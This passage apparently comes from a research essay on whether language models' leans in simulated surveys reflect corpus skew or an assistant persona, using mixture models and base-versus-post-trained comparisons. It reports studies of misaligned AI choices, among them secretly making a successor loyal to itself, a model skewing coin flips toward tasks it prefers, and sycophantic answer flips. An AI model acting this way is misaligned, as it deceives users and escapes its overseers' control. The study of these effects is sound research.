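If a model's yes share on item 1 is 0.70 and it reproduces a corpus in which group A has weight w, then 0.80w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.70, so w = 0.75. With the same weight, its yes share on item 2 should be 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.40. A share near 0.40 supports the corpus-skew explanation. A share of 0.25 is below both groups' shares on item 2 (0.30 and 0.70), so no mixture of the two groups can produce it.

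With many items, the experimenter can use the general formula. If w₀ is group A's share of the population, and p(A) and p(B) are the two groups' yes shares, then:

deviation = (w − w₀) × (p(A) − p(B))

The deviation should be proportional to the disagreement between the groups. Regressing the deviation on the disagreement gives a slope of 0.25 here and an intercept of zero. Changing the groups' weights cannot shift the distribution on items where the groups agree, so if the model also deviates on those items, something other than the balance between A and B is responsible. The experimenter should estimate the weight from some topics and test it on others.

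A share outside the range isn't conclusive by itself. With 100 sampled answers, a share of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.043, which puts the share about one standard error below 0.30. Sharpening can also move a mixture out of range. For example, tripling the log-odds of 0.40 gives 0.23. But sharpening would affect item 1 too, and no single combination of weight and sharpening factor gives 0.70 on item 1 and 0.25 on item 2.

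The test is also one-sided, because it can rule out a particular kind of skew but not a persona. Suppose a persona with group A's views determines half of the model's answers, and the other half match the population. The yes shares are then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70 on item 1 and 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40 on item 2, the same as in the skewed corpus.

Real populations have more than two groups, and finer groups make the mixture more flexible. For example, group A might consist of two equal halves that both answer yes to item 1 at a rate of 0.80, but to item 2 at rates of 0.10 and 0.50. The mixture can then produce a share of 0.25 on item 2, with weight 0.75 on the first half, 0.25 on group B and none on the second half. These weights fit both items perfectly, but they imply that a quarter of the population wrote none of the corpus. With enough groups, some set of weights will fit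 almost any result. It is therefore best to choose a few groups in advance, use far more items than groups, and check whether the estimated weights plausibly describe who writes online.

The weights may also differ by topic, because the people who write about guns are not the people who write about childcare. Boelaert and colleagues found that bias varied randomly from topic to topic, which is evidence against both one fixed set of weights and one persona. In their preprint, they describe each question as reaching a small and different region of "social space". The corpus account could explain this variation with separate weights for every topic, but it would then make few testable predictions beyond the range for each item.

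### What people write and what they answer

All of this assumes that a group's writing expresses the views its members report in surveys. Schmer-Galunder (2023) contrasts the values people report in the World Values Survey with those implicit in social media and political rhetoric, for which researchers lack comparable measures. People seldom post about subjects on which they have mild opinions, and those who post a lot may be unusual members of their group.

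The difference could change the verdict. Suppose 30% of group A's members would say yes to item 2 in a survey, but the group's posts support it only 10% of the time. A corpus with weight 0.75 on A would then give 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.25. A mixture of posts can therefore produce a share that no mixture of survey answers can. A better version of the test would estimate each group's shares from held-out text by authors whose group is known, instead of from a survey.

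*Beyond Marginal Distributions* offers some evidence on how well a group's writing can stand in for its survey answers. It tests OpinionGPT, a set of versions of one model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from a forum for one group, such as r/AskAGerman. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, these versions came closer to the groups' real answers than the original model did when prompted to play each group. So a group's posts carry information about its survey answers. However, neither method reproduced the correlations between human answers to different questions, and prompting came slightly closer than fine-tuning.

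### What further tests can separate

Because a skewed corpus and a persona can give the same shares on single items, the other tests change something besides the item.

| Test | Skewed mixture of authors | One persona |
|---|---|---|
| Name the population or source | The lean shrinks, most where there is plenty of text | The same lean remains for every group |
| Change the language | The lean follows the people who write in that language | The lean stays |
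| Generate several answers in one document | Documents differ about as much as their authors do | Every document has much the same author |
| Change the training text | The lean follows the new mix of authors | The lean moves only if the text changes the persona |

When the prompt names a population, a pure predictor should imitate that population's authors, so their share of the whole corpus should no longer affect its answers. Suppose yes is the left-wing answer to item 1. When the prompt names each group in turn, the skewed model should return to yes shares of about 0.80 and 0.40, while a model with a left-wing persona might produce 0.85 and 0.50.

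In practice, a skewed corpus can still bias a model's answers when the prompt names a group. A model asked to answer as Pakistanis has learned about them mainly from Pakistanis who write online and foreigners who write about Pakistan. Qi and colleagues found that naming the country improved GPT-3.5's match only slightly, and reduced the advantage of rich and Western countries without removing it. A persona could explain this, but so could sparse or second-hand text. Testing groups that write a great deal, such as American conservatives, would give a clearer result, because a lack of text would be a less likely explanation for any remaining bias.

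The model's descriptions of people in general may also be skewed. Atari and colleagues asked GPT 1,100 times how an average person might complete sentences beginning "I am". People in Western countries tend to answer with personal traits, while people in many other societies tend to mention family ties and social roles. GPT's answers resembled those of Westerners. This is an error in describing other people, so it could arise without a persona whose own traits affect the answers.

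More detailed prompts produce errors in several directions. According to *Necessary for What?* (2026), models given a real respondent's demographic record make groups look too similar. They preserve differences in circumstances but flatten or reverse differences in attitudes, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups. A persona that affected every answer would make groups look alike, but so would ordinary flattening.

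An experimenter can also vary the stated source of a text. A prompt might present the next sentence as a letter to a conservative newspaper, a post on a left-wing forum or a transcript of a street interview. Held-out text from each source provides a target, and a pure predictor should match all three. If a model leaned left of each target by a similar amount, the overall balance of its corpus would not explain the lean.

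Changing the prompt's language while keeping the population the same also changes who is likely to have written the relevant training text. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, found that four models' answers to 260 items grouped by language more than by model. However, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one model's moral judgements varied with the language without reproducing the differences between countries. Switching languages therefore doesn't simply replace one set of authors with a representative sample of another.

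### Several answers in one document

A corpus with many authors and a single persona should differ most in variety. Consider two models, both with yes shares of 0.70 on item 1 and 0.40 on item 2. The first is the skewed mixture from the earlier table. For each document, it draws an author from group A with probability 0.75 and otherwise from group B, and the author answers both items. An author who says yes to item 1 is more likely to be an A, and so less likely to say yes to item 2. If answers within each group are independent, the covariance between the two items is:

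w(1 − w) × (0.80 − 0.40) × (0.30 − 0.70) = 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.40 × (−0.40) = −0.03

This gives a correlation of −0.13, compared with −0.16 in the real population. The second model writes every document as one undecided character who says yes to item 1 with probability 70% and to item 2 with probability 40%, independently, so its correlation is zero. The two models deviate identically from the population on each item and differ only in their joint answers. With 1,000 documents, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.03, so the difference between −0.13 and zero is detectable.

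The experimenter has to generate both answers in the same document, because in separate runs the first model would draw a new author each time and the correlation between its answers would disappear. In a shared document, the model may repeat the letter it has just given, so the experimenter must vary the order of items and options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* describes a demanding version, in which a model fills in whole questionnaires in sequence and a classifier tries to tell them from real ones. The classifier can use any combination of answers, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose the pair of items beforehand.

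*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of simulated surveys score one question at a time. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), if each simulated respondent were a random draw from the people who fit its description, the description should predict the simulated answers about as well as it predicts real ones. The simulated answers should also vary along as many dimensions as real ones do.

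*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two simulated samples with World Values Survey data. On average, the samples had 24% and 23% of the human standard deviation, and their answers varied less than people's on every item. On eight items, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. An unrepresentative set of authors might disagree less than the public does, but it is hard to believe that they never disagreed on these items, so a plain mixture of their views cannot be the whole explanation.

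Sharpening is another possible explanation besides a persona, because it would also turn a large majority into unanimity. The exception was homosexuality, which the paper calls Singapore's one live moral cleavage and on which the samples kept 70% and 66% of the human standard deviation. This supports sharpening, which leaves most variety where opinion is closely divided, whereas one character with settled views would have no particular reason to vary its answers there.

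The correlations between items are evidence against a single persona, at least in one setting. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models simulated Americans from demographic descriptions. Their answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in human samples. Between two human samples, the correlations differed by a factor of 0.98 to 1.08. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it does among people, and simulated members of the same party were too alike. If the models had replaced the respondents' opinions with one character's, the correlations would have been too low.

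Corpus skew might still contribute to this excess. People who argue about politics online may hold more consistent opinions than most voters, so a model that reproduced their writing would make the public look too ideological. A researcher could check by comparing the simulated answers with those of survey respondents who say they often post about politics. If the correlations matched that group's, the model would be simulating a real group, but one that doesn't represent the public. Correcting the share of answers to each item would not fix the correlations in either case. In one dataset, they were still 1.54 and 2.43 times the human level after such a correction.

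### Changing the training text

The most direct way to test the corpus explanation is to change the corpus. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. The first corpus was ordinary web text, and the second left out most documents about AI. The third added to the ordinary corpus synthetic stories, articles and papers in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth added ones in which they behaved well. The synthetic text made up about 1% of each of these last two corpora.

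The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. They averaged the results over both orders of the options and four small format changes. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in a second set.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
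|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The training text affected the models' choices. Examples of well-behaved AI also had an effect in scenarios that no synthetic document covered. Examples of badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, which did not extend to those scenarios. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

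The bad examples had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model that had read them throughout its training made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Only versions of the experiment that introduced the documents late in training showed the result Marks and colleagues cite, that descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant after post-training. Because of the cost, Tice and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the rise from 45% to 51% deserves less confidence than the fall to 9%.

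These results don't distinguish corpus skew from a persona, because both accounts predict them. A pure predictor trained on thousands of stories about honest AI should predict that an AI assistant will be honest. Under the persona account, the model has learned what sort of character the Assistant is. It would be useful to also have the same models answer a survey as American adults. If the documents changed only how the models answer as an AI, the models would be predicting different characters separately. If the simulated Americans also became more scrupulous, a trait of the AI character would be affecting the answers the models give as other people.

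A corpus can also pass on a bias that its writers don't share. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, changed the prompt instead of the training text. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and reported choices people had made between them. In one version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which doesn't show that they like Tenits more. The models still tended to favour the currency that people had chosen. In another study, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the summaries reported a stronger effect, even though the summaries described it as a bias.

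The second result is less surprising because the models were instructed to use only the information provided. Text in a prompt may also have more influence than the same text among billions of training documents. But if training works in a similar way, a neutral report that most people support a policy could make a model more supportive of that policy, regardless of who wrote the report. The reweighting test is based on counts of authors, so it would not detect a skew in what the texts describe.

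For an experiment on survey answers, a researcher would need corpora with different mixes of authors. They could train the same small model twice, once on equal amounts of text from groups A and B and once on a corpus with three-quarters of its text from A. If each group's writing reflects its survey answers, the model's share of yes answers should rise from 0.60 to 0.70 on item 1 and fall from 0.50 to 0.40 on item 2. A lean that stayed the same in both models would have to come from something other than the mix of authors.

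### Where the two explanations overlap

Corpus skew is a source of a lean and a persona is a form the lean can take, so one model can have both. Marks and colleagues argue that every persona starts in the corpus. Their evidence includes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a sentence about its secret goal and wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, which is common in stories about dangerous AI. If post-training selects a character who appears in the corpus as a liberal professional, the resulting lean belongs to a persona and also comes from the corpus.

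It is less clear whether a typical corpus author counts as a persona. Marks and colleagues point out that a story has an implicit author as well as characters, and a model has to predict that author's choices too. If the model treats every document without a named author as the work of the same educated, left-leaning American, that author meets part of the definition of a persona, because one set of traits shapes answers on many topics. A mixture of 75% A and 25% B doesn't meet that part of the definition, because although it leans towards A on average, a quarter of its documents come from someone who leans the other way.

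A practical way to distinguish a default author from a persona in the stronger sense is to test whether the traits persist when the prompt names someone else. A default author should disappear when the model has to write as a Polish farmer, whereas a persona would still affect the farmer's answers. This matters to anyone who simulates a survey, because a better description of the respondents would correct for a default author but not for a persona. If the corpus has too little text by Polish farmers to settle the question, a coin flip with consequences attached offers a separate check, since its correct odds do not depend on who wrote the text.

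## Comparing base and post-trained models

Pre-training and post-training can each make a model lean politically, and the finished model's answers don't show which one did. Many developers of open models release both the base model and the post-trained model made from it. The two have the same architecture and pre-training corpus, so if they answer the same prompts differently, post-training caused the difference. If both lean left by the same amount, the lean probably comes from pre-training. If only the post-trained model leans left, post-training either introduced the lean or brought it out.

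The distinction between base and post-trained models is less clear for some recent models, because assistants wrote part of their pre-training text. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, point out that Alibaba used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pre-training data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. A base model trained on such data may already have some of an Assistant's habits.

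### Size and coherence

Post-training can change how large a model's deviations are and how well they agree in direction. Size is the average absolute keyed deviation across topics. Coherence compares the average lean with that size:

coherence = |average of D| / average of |D|

The measure is 1 if the deviations on every topic are in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out. It averages 0.23 for 12 equally large deviations in random directions, so a low value is not evidence of a shared direction.

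Suppose a base model's deviations have a size of 0.10 and an average lean of +0.02, which makes their coherence 0.2. The table gives four invented outcomes of post-training.

| Size | Average lean | Coherence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (up) | +0.12 | 0.8 (up) | Post-training added a shared lean |
| 0.30 (up) | +0.06 | 0.2 (same) | It exaggerated every existing deviation |
| 0.05 (down) | +0.04 | 0.8 (up) | It removed topic-specific errors but strengthened the lean |
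| 0.05 (down) | +0.005 | 0.1 (down) | It brought the model closer to the target |

The table lists the average lean separately because coherence can rise while the lean stays the same. If post-training cut the size to 0.025 and left the lean at the base model's +0.02, coherence would rise to 0.8. The lean can also grow without any new preference, as in the second row, where post-training tripled every deviation, whether left or right.

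A regression across items helps to separate a new lean from sharpening:

logit(post-trained share) = a + g × logit(base share)

This regression is the same as the earlier one against a target, except that the base model's share replaces the target share. The intercept a therefore measures how far post-training shifted the model's answers on an item where the base model was evenly split.

| Base share | Sharpening only (a = 0, g = 3) | New lean only (a = 0.5, g = 1) |
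|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A positive intercept shows that post-training changed the model, but the change isn't necessarily an error, since post-training might correct a base model that leaned too far right. The experimenter therefore still needs the keyed deviations from the target to tell whether the change is an error.

Noise in the base model's shares can also create a false intercept. Suppose post-training only doubles the log-odds, and the base model's average log-odds are 0.2. If half the variation in the measured base values is noise, the fitted slope drops from 2 to 1, and the intercept becomes 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Measuring the base model with two independent sets of prompts lets the experimenter estimate the noise and correct for it.

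### A fair comparison

A base model treats a prompt as the start of a document, while a post-trained model usually treats it as a request. Gupta and colleagues gave both models byte-identical prompts, so only the models' weights differed. However, the markers that divide a chat into turns may mean little to a base model. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models learn from examples. They gave base models plain text with the labels "Description", "Input" and "Output". They tried post-trained models on the same text and on two chat versions, and kept whichever worked best. Each model then gets a format it can handle, but the base and post-trained models may get different formats.

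The safest design is to test both models in both chat and plain text. If the post-trained model leans left only in chat, the lean is specific to the Assistant's replies. If it also leans left in plain text and the base model doesn't, post-training has changed more than the model's behavior in dialogue.

The experimenter also needs to check that the base model understands the task. One check is how much probability it gives to valid answers. Without worked examples, the base models in *Spectrum Tuning* put only about 50% of their probability on valid answers. The paper reasonably rescales these answers to total 100%, but the result then describes only about half of the model's original probability. Worked examples help if their answers favour neither side. A second check is a positive control, such as stating in both models' prompts that the respondents are strongly left-wing.

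Intermediate checkpoints can show which post-training step introduced a deviation, which a comparison of only the base and final models can't. The OLMo and Tülu 3 projects released versions of their models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example replies, and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

### Larger distances from the target

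Sorensen and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets, most of them distributions of human answers. They gave each model a description of the setting and a question, with no examples, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution and the target. The table shows results for four of the datasets, with the base model's divergence before the arrow and the tuned model's after it.

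| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| International opinion polls | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Book preferences | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

The post-trained model was further from the target than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons across the seven datasets. The exception was Llama on the urn task. Post-training increases the size of deviations in these models, but the divergence doesn't record their direction, so the results don't show whether the deviations also become more coherent.

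Sorensen and colleagues attribute most of the increase to distributions that put nearly all the probability on one answer. Another of their tests supports this. They showed models some of one person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked for the next one. Gemma's most likely answer was right about as often after instruction tuning (40.4%) as before (42.1%), but the tuned model was far too confident. Its average loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of 22% before tuning and under 2% after.

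The tuned models also don't seem to have lost the information they need to match a target distribution. Sorensen and colleagues developed a further round of training that teaches a model to predict the next draw from a distribution given many earlier ones. This training reduced the average divergence of instruction-tuned models on unseen datasets from 0.228 to 0.069, the same figure they reached when starting from base weights.

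Kambhatla and colleagues did not compare matched base models, but their results suggest that much of the distance in other post-trained models also comes from the models' confidence. They used human answers to fit a regression that corrects each of a model's probabilities without using the content of the answer. The regression cannot move probability from left-wing to right-wing answers based on their politics, yet it improved the match in 94.8% of settings. Some of the improvement may come simply from making the probabilities more even. In one World Values Survey setting, three of the five main models ended with the same score, as they would if the regression had given every option equal probability.

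### Fewer different answers

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured concentration without a target distribution. For each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, Liu drew ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B and ten from the post-trained version. Liu then grouped each model's answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.26 groups per question, and the post-trained model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model.

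Most of this gap may depend on the 40-token limit on answers. When Liu repeated the test on 50 questions, the post-trained model averaged 3.02 groups at 40 tokens, 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Part of this change occurs because longer texts are less likely to count as similar under this measure. The post-trained model may also begin its answers in the same way and vary them later, so the headline result is mainly about how answers begin.

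Two other families lost much less variety, as the average number of groups at each stage shows.

| Models | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 to Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu identifies DPO as the main cause of the lost variety in Zephyr because the share of questions with only one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage, or from three questions to eight. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount during SFT as during DPO, so the evidence for blaming DPO in particular is weak. In Tülu 3, the final stages restored most of the variety that SFT had removed.

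Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean a larger deviation. If a question has one correct answer, a model that gives it every time has done well. On opinion questions and coin flips, concentrated answers alone don't show a shared lean.

### Cues that change the answer

Gupta and colleagues come closer to testing coherence. They gave five pairs of models multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue. In one, the user adds a remark such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Other cues insert an irrelevant fact or argument, misleading worked examples, or a false record of the model's earlier answer. A "flip" is a question that the model answers correctly without the cue but answers as the cue suggests when the cue is present.

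| Family | Flips, base | Flips, post-trained (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

Four of the base models almost never followed the cues. Qwen2.5 was the exception. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the assistant-written text in its pre-training data may have contributed, but they could not test this.

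The counts exaggerate the contrast if a base model answers fewer questions correctly without the cue, because it then has fewer chances to flip. The OLMo-2 rates avoid this problem because they include only the questions that each version got right without the cue. The base model flipped on 5.3% of its questions, and the version after SFT flipped on 57.7%. At least in OLMo-2, most of the susceptibility appeared during SFT.

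A tendency to follow seven kinds of cue could look like one trait, such as a suggestible character, so Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. A model's internal state at the end of a prompt is a long list of numbers. For each cue, they averaged these states over the prompts where the model flipped and over those where it resisted, and took the difference as a direction. When they tested a cue's direction on a dataset they had left out, it ranked a random flip above a random resisted prompt 69–82% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Subtracting the direction from the model's internal state restored the right answer in 7–20% of flips, while subtracting a random direction did so in under 5%.

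The base models flipped too rarely to repeat this, so the researchers used the post-trained model's flips to label the base model's internal states. They also ran the same prompts without the cue, in case the flipped questions were harder. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue improved the ranking by only 1–9 percentage points over this control. The base and post-trained directions in those families were nearly unrelated, with cosines of 0.04–0.10 (1 would mean the same direction). Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning makes the signal three to five times as strong. That ratio is rough, because it compares the base model with a control for difficulty but the post-trained model with chance.

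No single direction accounted for all the cues. In Qwen, the directions for four of them were similar, with cosines of 0.72–0.85, but in Llama the same four had an average cosine of 0.07. A user's suggestion and a false record of the model's earlier answer both give the model an answer to stick to, yet their directions in Llama were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.25. The directions still overlapped in their effects. In Llama, another cue's direction corrected an average of 21.9% of the flips a cue had caused, compared with 29.2% for the cue's own direction and 0.8% for a random one. The models' behaviour therefore looks more unified than its internal causes.

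For the persona test, this susceptibility to cues counts as a response habit. A model that follows cues will lean left when the prompt hints at a left-wing answer and right when it hints at a right-wing one, so its deviations cancel out if the hints are balanced. But if the prompts consistently hint in one direction, even too slightly for the experimenter to notice, the susceptibility can produce a false lean that appears only in the post-trained model.

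### Neutral scores and incoherent answers

In an early and influential comparison, *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most tests placed the chat models left of centre, but not the base models. If base models really were politically neutral, any lean in their post-trained versions would have to come from post-training, but Rozado considered the base results inconclusive because those models often failed to answer the questions. On average, 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models.

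Even the valid answers were hard to interpret. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the test's options, then checked a sample by hand. The manual and automated labels agreed on 93% of the chat models' responses but only 56% of the base models'. Random answers usually average out near the centre of a balanced test, so they can make a model look much more moderate than it is. For example, a model with a true score of −4 would score about −1.6 if 60% of its recorded answers were random.

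*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found the same pattern on three political tests, with base models near the centre. But three other methods in the report showed a very mild left-wing lean in base models. The report suggests that incoherent test answers could explain the difference. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis for the smallest instruction-tuned models in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, so a neutral score may not be meaningful even after post-training.

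A base model can also score near the centre because it writes in the voices of many different partisans. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 phrases, many of them political. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model summarised several points of view on the political prompts. The base model's texts might average close to neutral even if few of them were neutral individually.

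Repeated measurements can distinguish these cases. A model with moderate views should give similar answers when a question is reworded, while a model that answers at random will not. Collecting several answers in one document can identify a base model that writes in the voices of many different partisans.

Tam argues that the base model's partisan structure survives post-training but no longer reaches the output. The evidence is an internal direction that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Along this direction, the standard deviation of the 84 prompts' scores fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the post-trained one. However, Tam found the direction in the post-trained model, and cautions that the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship. The post-trained scores also averaged 0.169, which is on the Republican side. An experimenter who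 treated those scores as keyed deviations would find a highly coherent right-wing lean, even though the output text was balanced.

Tam also suggests that other studies may find a left-wing lean because they force models to choose. Forced choices may well exaggerate a lean, but survey respondents have to choose too. If a model simulating those respondents gives answers that are too far left on most topics, it has misrepresented them, even if its essays are balanced.

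### Assigned personas before and after training

Zhou and colleagues studied how post-training changes a model's response to a persona assigned in the prompt. They tested seven pairs of base and post-trained open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 57 attributes in 12 categories, including age, values, health and daily habits. Each prompt contained four worked examples with balanced answers, a short statement about the person, a situation, and a choice between A and B. They changed one attribute at a time, for example from low to high risk tolerance, and measured the change in the log-odds of A.

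Post-training changed these effects unevenly. If it had simply made models more responsive to personas, it would have multiplied every effect by the same number. The average effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

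To test whether the unevenness was systematic, they used 181 questions to estimate a separate multiplier, or gain, for each combination, then used these gains to predict effects on 45 new questions. The separate gains predicted better than a single gain in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was significant under the strictest test only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The improvement was also modest, and in OLMo-3 the separate gains reduced squared error by an amount equal to about 3% of the effects' total squared size.

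Zhou and colleagues tested whether multiplying all the effects by a single number predicted the result of each training stage better than assuming no change. In the three families with intermediate checkpoints, the multiplier left 63–97% of the no-change prediction error for the step from base to SFT, but only 22–31% for the step from SFT to DPO. This suggests that SFT rearranges the effects, while DPO mostly scales them. In OLMo-3, the contrast was large (97% against 27%) even though the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts, so the size of the changes doesn't seem to explain it there.

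The gains transferred poorly between models and between prompt wordings. One model's pattern of gains, with only its overall strength adjusted for another model, predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. When the prompt was reworded, gains estimated again for the new wording beat the old ones in all six pairs tested, and in OLMo-3, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 the old gains did significantly worse than a single multiplier. The old pattern transferred better when only the worked examples changed, still helping in four of six pairs, and in a separate study it often remained useful across five countries.

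Adding other information about the person mattered even more. In the base models, a trait inserted into a full profile had only 2–10% of the effect it had on its own. A persona's effect measured with a one-line description may therefore differ from its effect in a realistic simulated respondent.

Models that responded more strongly to personas were not better at simulating people. In six of eight comparisons on American survey questions, the more responsive checkpoint matched human answers less well, and that checkpoint was always the post-trained one. Adjusting each model's temperature to fit human answers removed nearly all of this disadvantage, so most of it came from overconfidence. However, adjusting temperature could not correct the order of the groups. In a separate set of surveys, the base models correctly predicted the direction of a difference between human groups 54–70% of the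 time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. Post-training changed the models' accuracy significantly only in Llama 3.1, where it helped.

These results are only indirect evidence about a default persona, because each effect is a difference between two assigned personas. Suppose the Assistant's caution lowers the log-odds of a risky choice by 0.4, whoever the model is playing. The log-odds might then be 0.6 for a risk-taker and −1.4 for a cautious person, instead of 1.0 and −1.0. The difference is 2.0 either way, so the measure cannot detect the Assistant's influence. The gains also cannot represent an effect that post-training creates but that was absent in the base model, because multiplying zero by any gain gives zero.

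The study's main lesson for the persona test is that the experimenter needs to run every checkpoint on the full set of wordings. If post-training changes a model's responses to different wordings in different ways, a lean that appears after SFT in a single prompt may be specific to that prompt.

### A new lean or an amplified one

The best evidence that post-training can create a coherent bias comes from tasks with a clear baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured coin-flip outcomes that led to tasks it prefers, while its base model stayed near 50%. In four of five model families, only the post-trained models regularly followed misleading cues. Post-training could produce a large preference just by sharpening a very small one in the base model, but that would not easily explain why the internal directions for the cues were almost unrelated before and after post-training.

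There is more evidence that political opinions are inherited from pre-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in training data with those of Pythia, Falcon and several OLMo-3 checkpoints on eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88. The pre-training corpora also contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the post-training data. If the correlation rests on only eight points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. A shift of the same size on every issue would also leave the correlation unchanged. The very mild left-wing lean in base models also suggests inheritance, as does the related internal direction that *The Assistant Axis* reports in base models.

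Under the persona selection model, both claims can be partly right. Suppose half of a base model's documents come from left-wing speakers who say yes to each of two questions 80% of the time, and half from right-wing speakers who say yes 20% of the time. The base model's share of yes answers is then 50% on each question, which matches an evenly divided population. If post-training selects the left-wing speakers, the share rises to 80% on both. The average lean is new, and the regression above would correctly give a positive intercept, but the character behind the lean was already in the base model.

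Average answers can't show whether post-training selected an existing character or built one from scratch, but several answers from the same document might. In this example, the base model's answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.36 within a document. With many more questions, an experimenter could check whether the post-trained model's pattern of answers matches a kind of speaker the base model already produces.

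The evidence that post-training increases the size of deviations is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them coherent. Most comparisons with human answers don't report the direction of the deviations, and most political tests have no target distribution to compare the model's answers with. OLMo-3 would be a good model for studying coherence, because its developers released both the checkpoints and the training data. A researcher could ask each checkpoint how American adults answered a balanced set of survey questions, in plain text and in chat, and calculate the keyed deviations at every stage. If the average lean grew in proportion to the other deviations, amplification would be enough to explain it. If the lean appeared at SFT, in every wording, on questions where the base model had been evenly split, post-training would be the more likely source.

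## What a shared direction does and does not show about a persona

Suppose a model's simulated Americans lean left on most topics and in several languages, balanced statements and reversed options don't remove the lean, and no plausible mix of authors reproduces it. The experimenter can then reasonably predict that the model will lean left on a new topic. But these results don't show that a persona causes the lean, because several mechanisms inside the model could produce it.

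### Three readings of the coin flip

Marks and colleagues faced this problem with their own coin-flip result, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured outcomes that led to tasks it prefers, even though it was writing the user's words. They give three possible explanations:

- The network has preferences of its own, which mirror the Assistant's. They call this the shoggoth view, after an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask.
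- The network has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.
- The network is still a simulator, but the Assistant's traits leak into other text, or into every character it plays.

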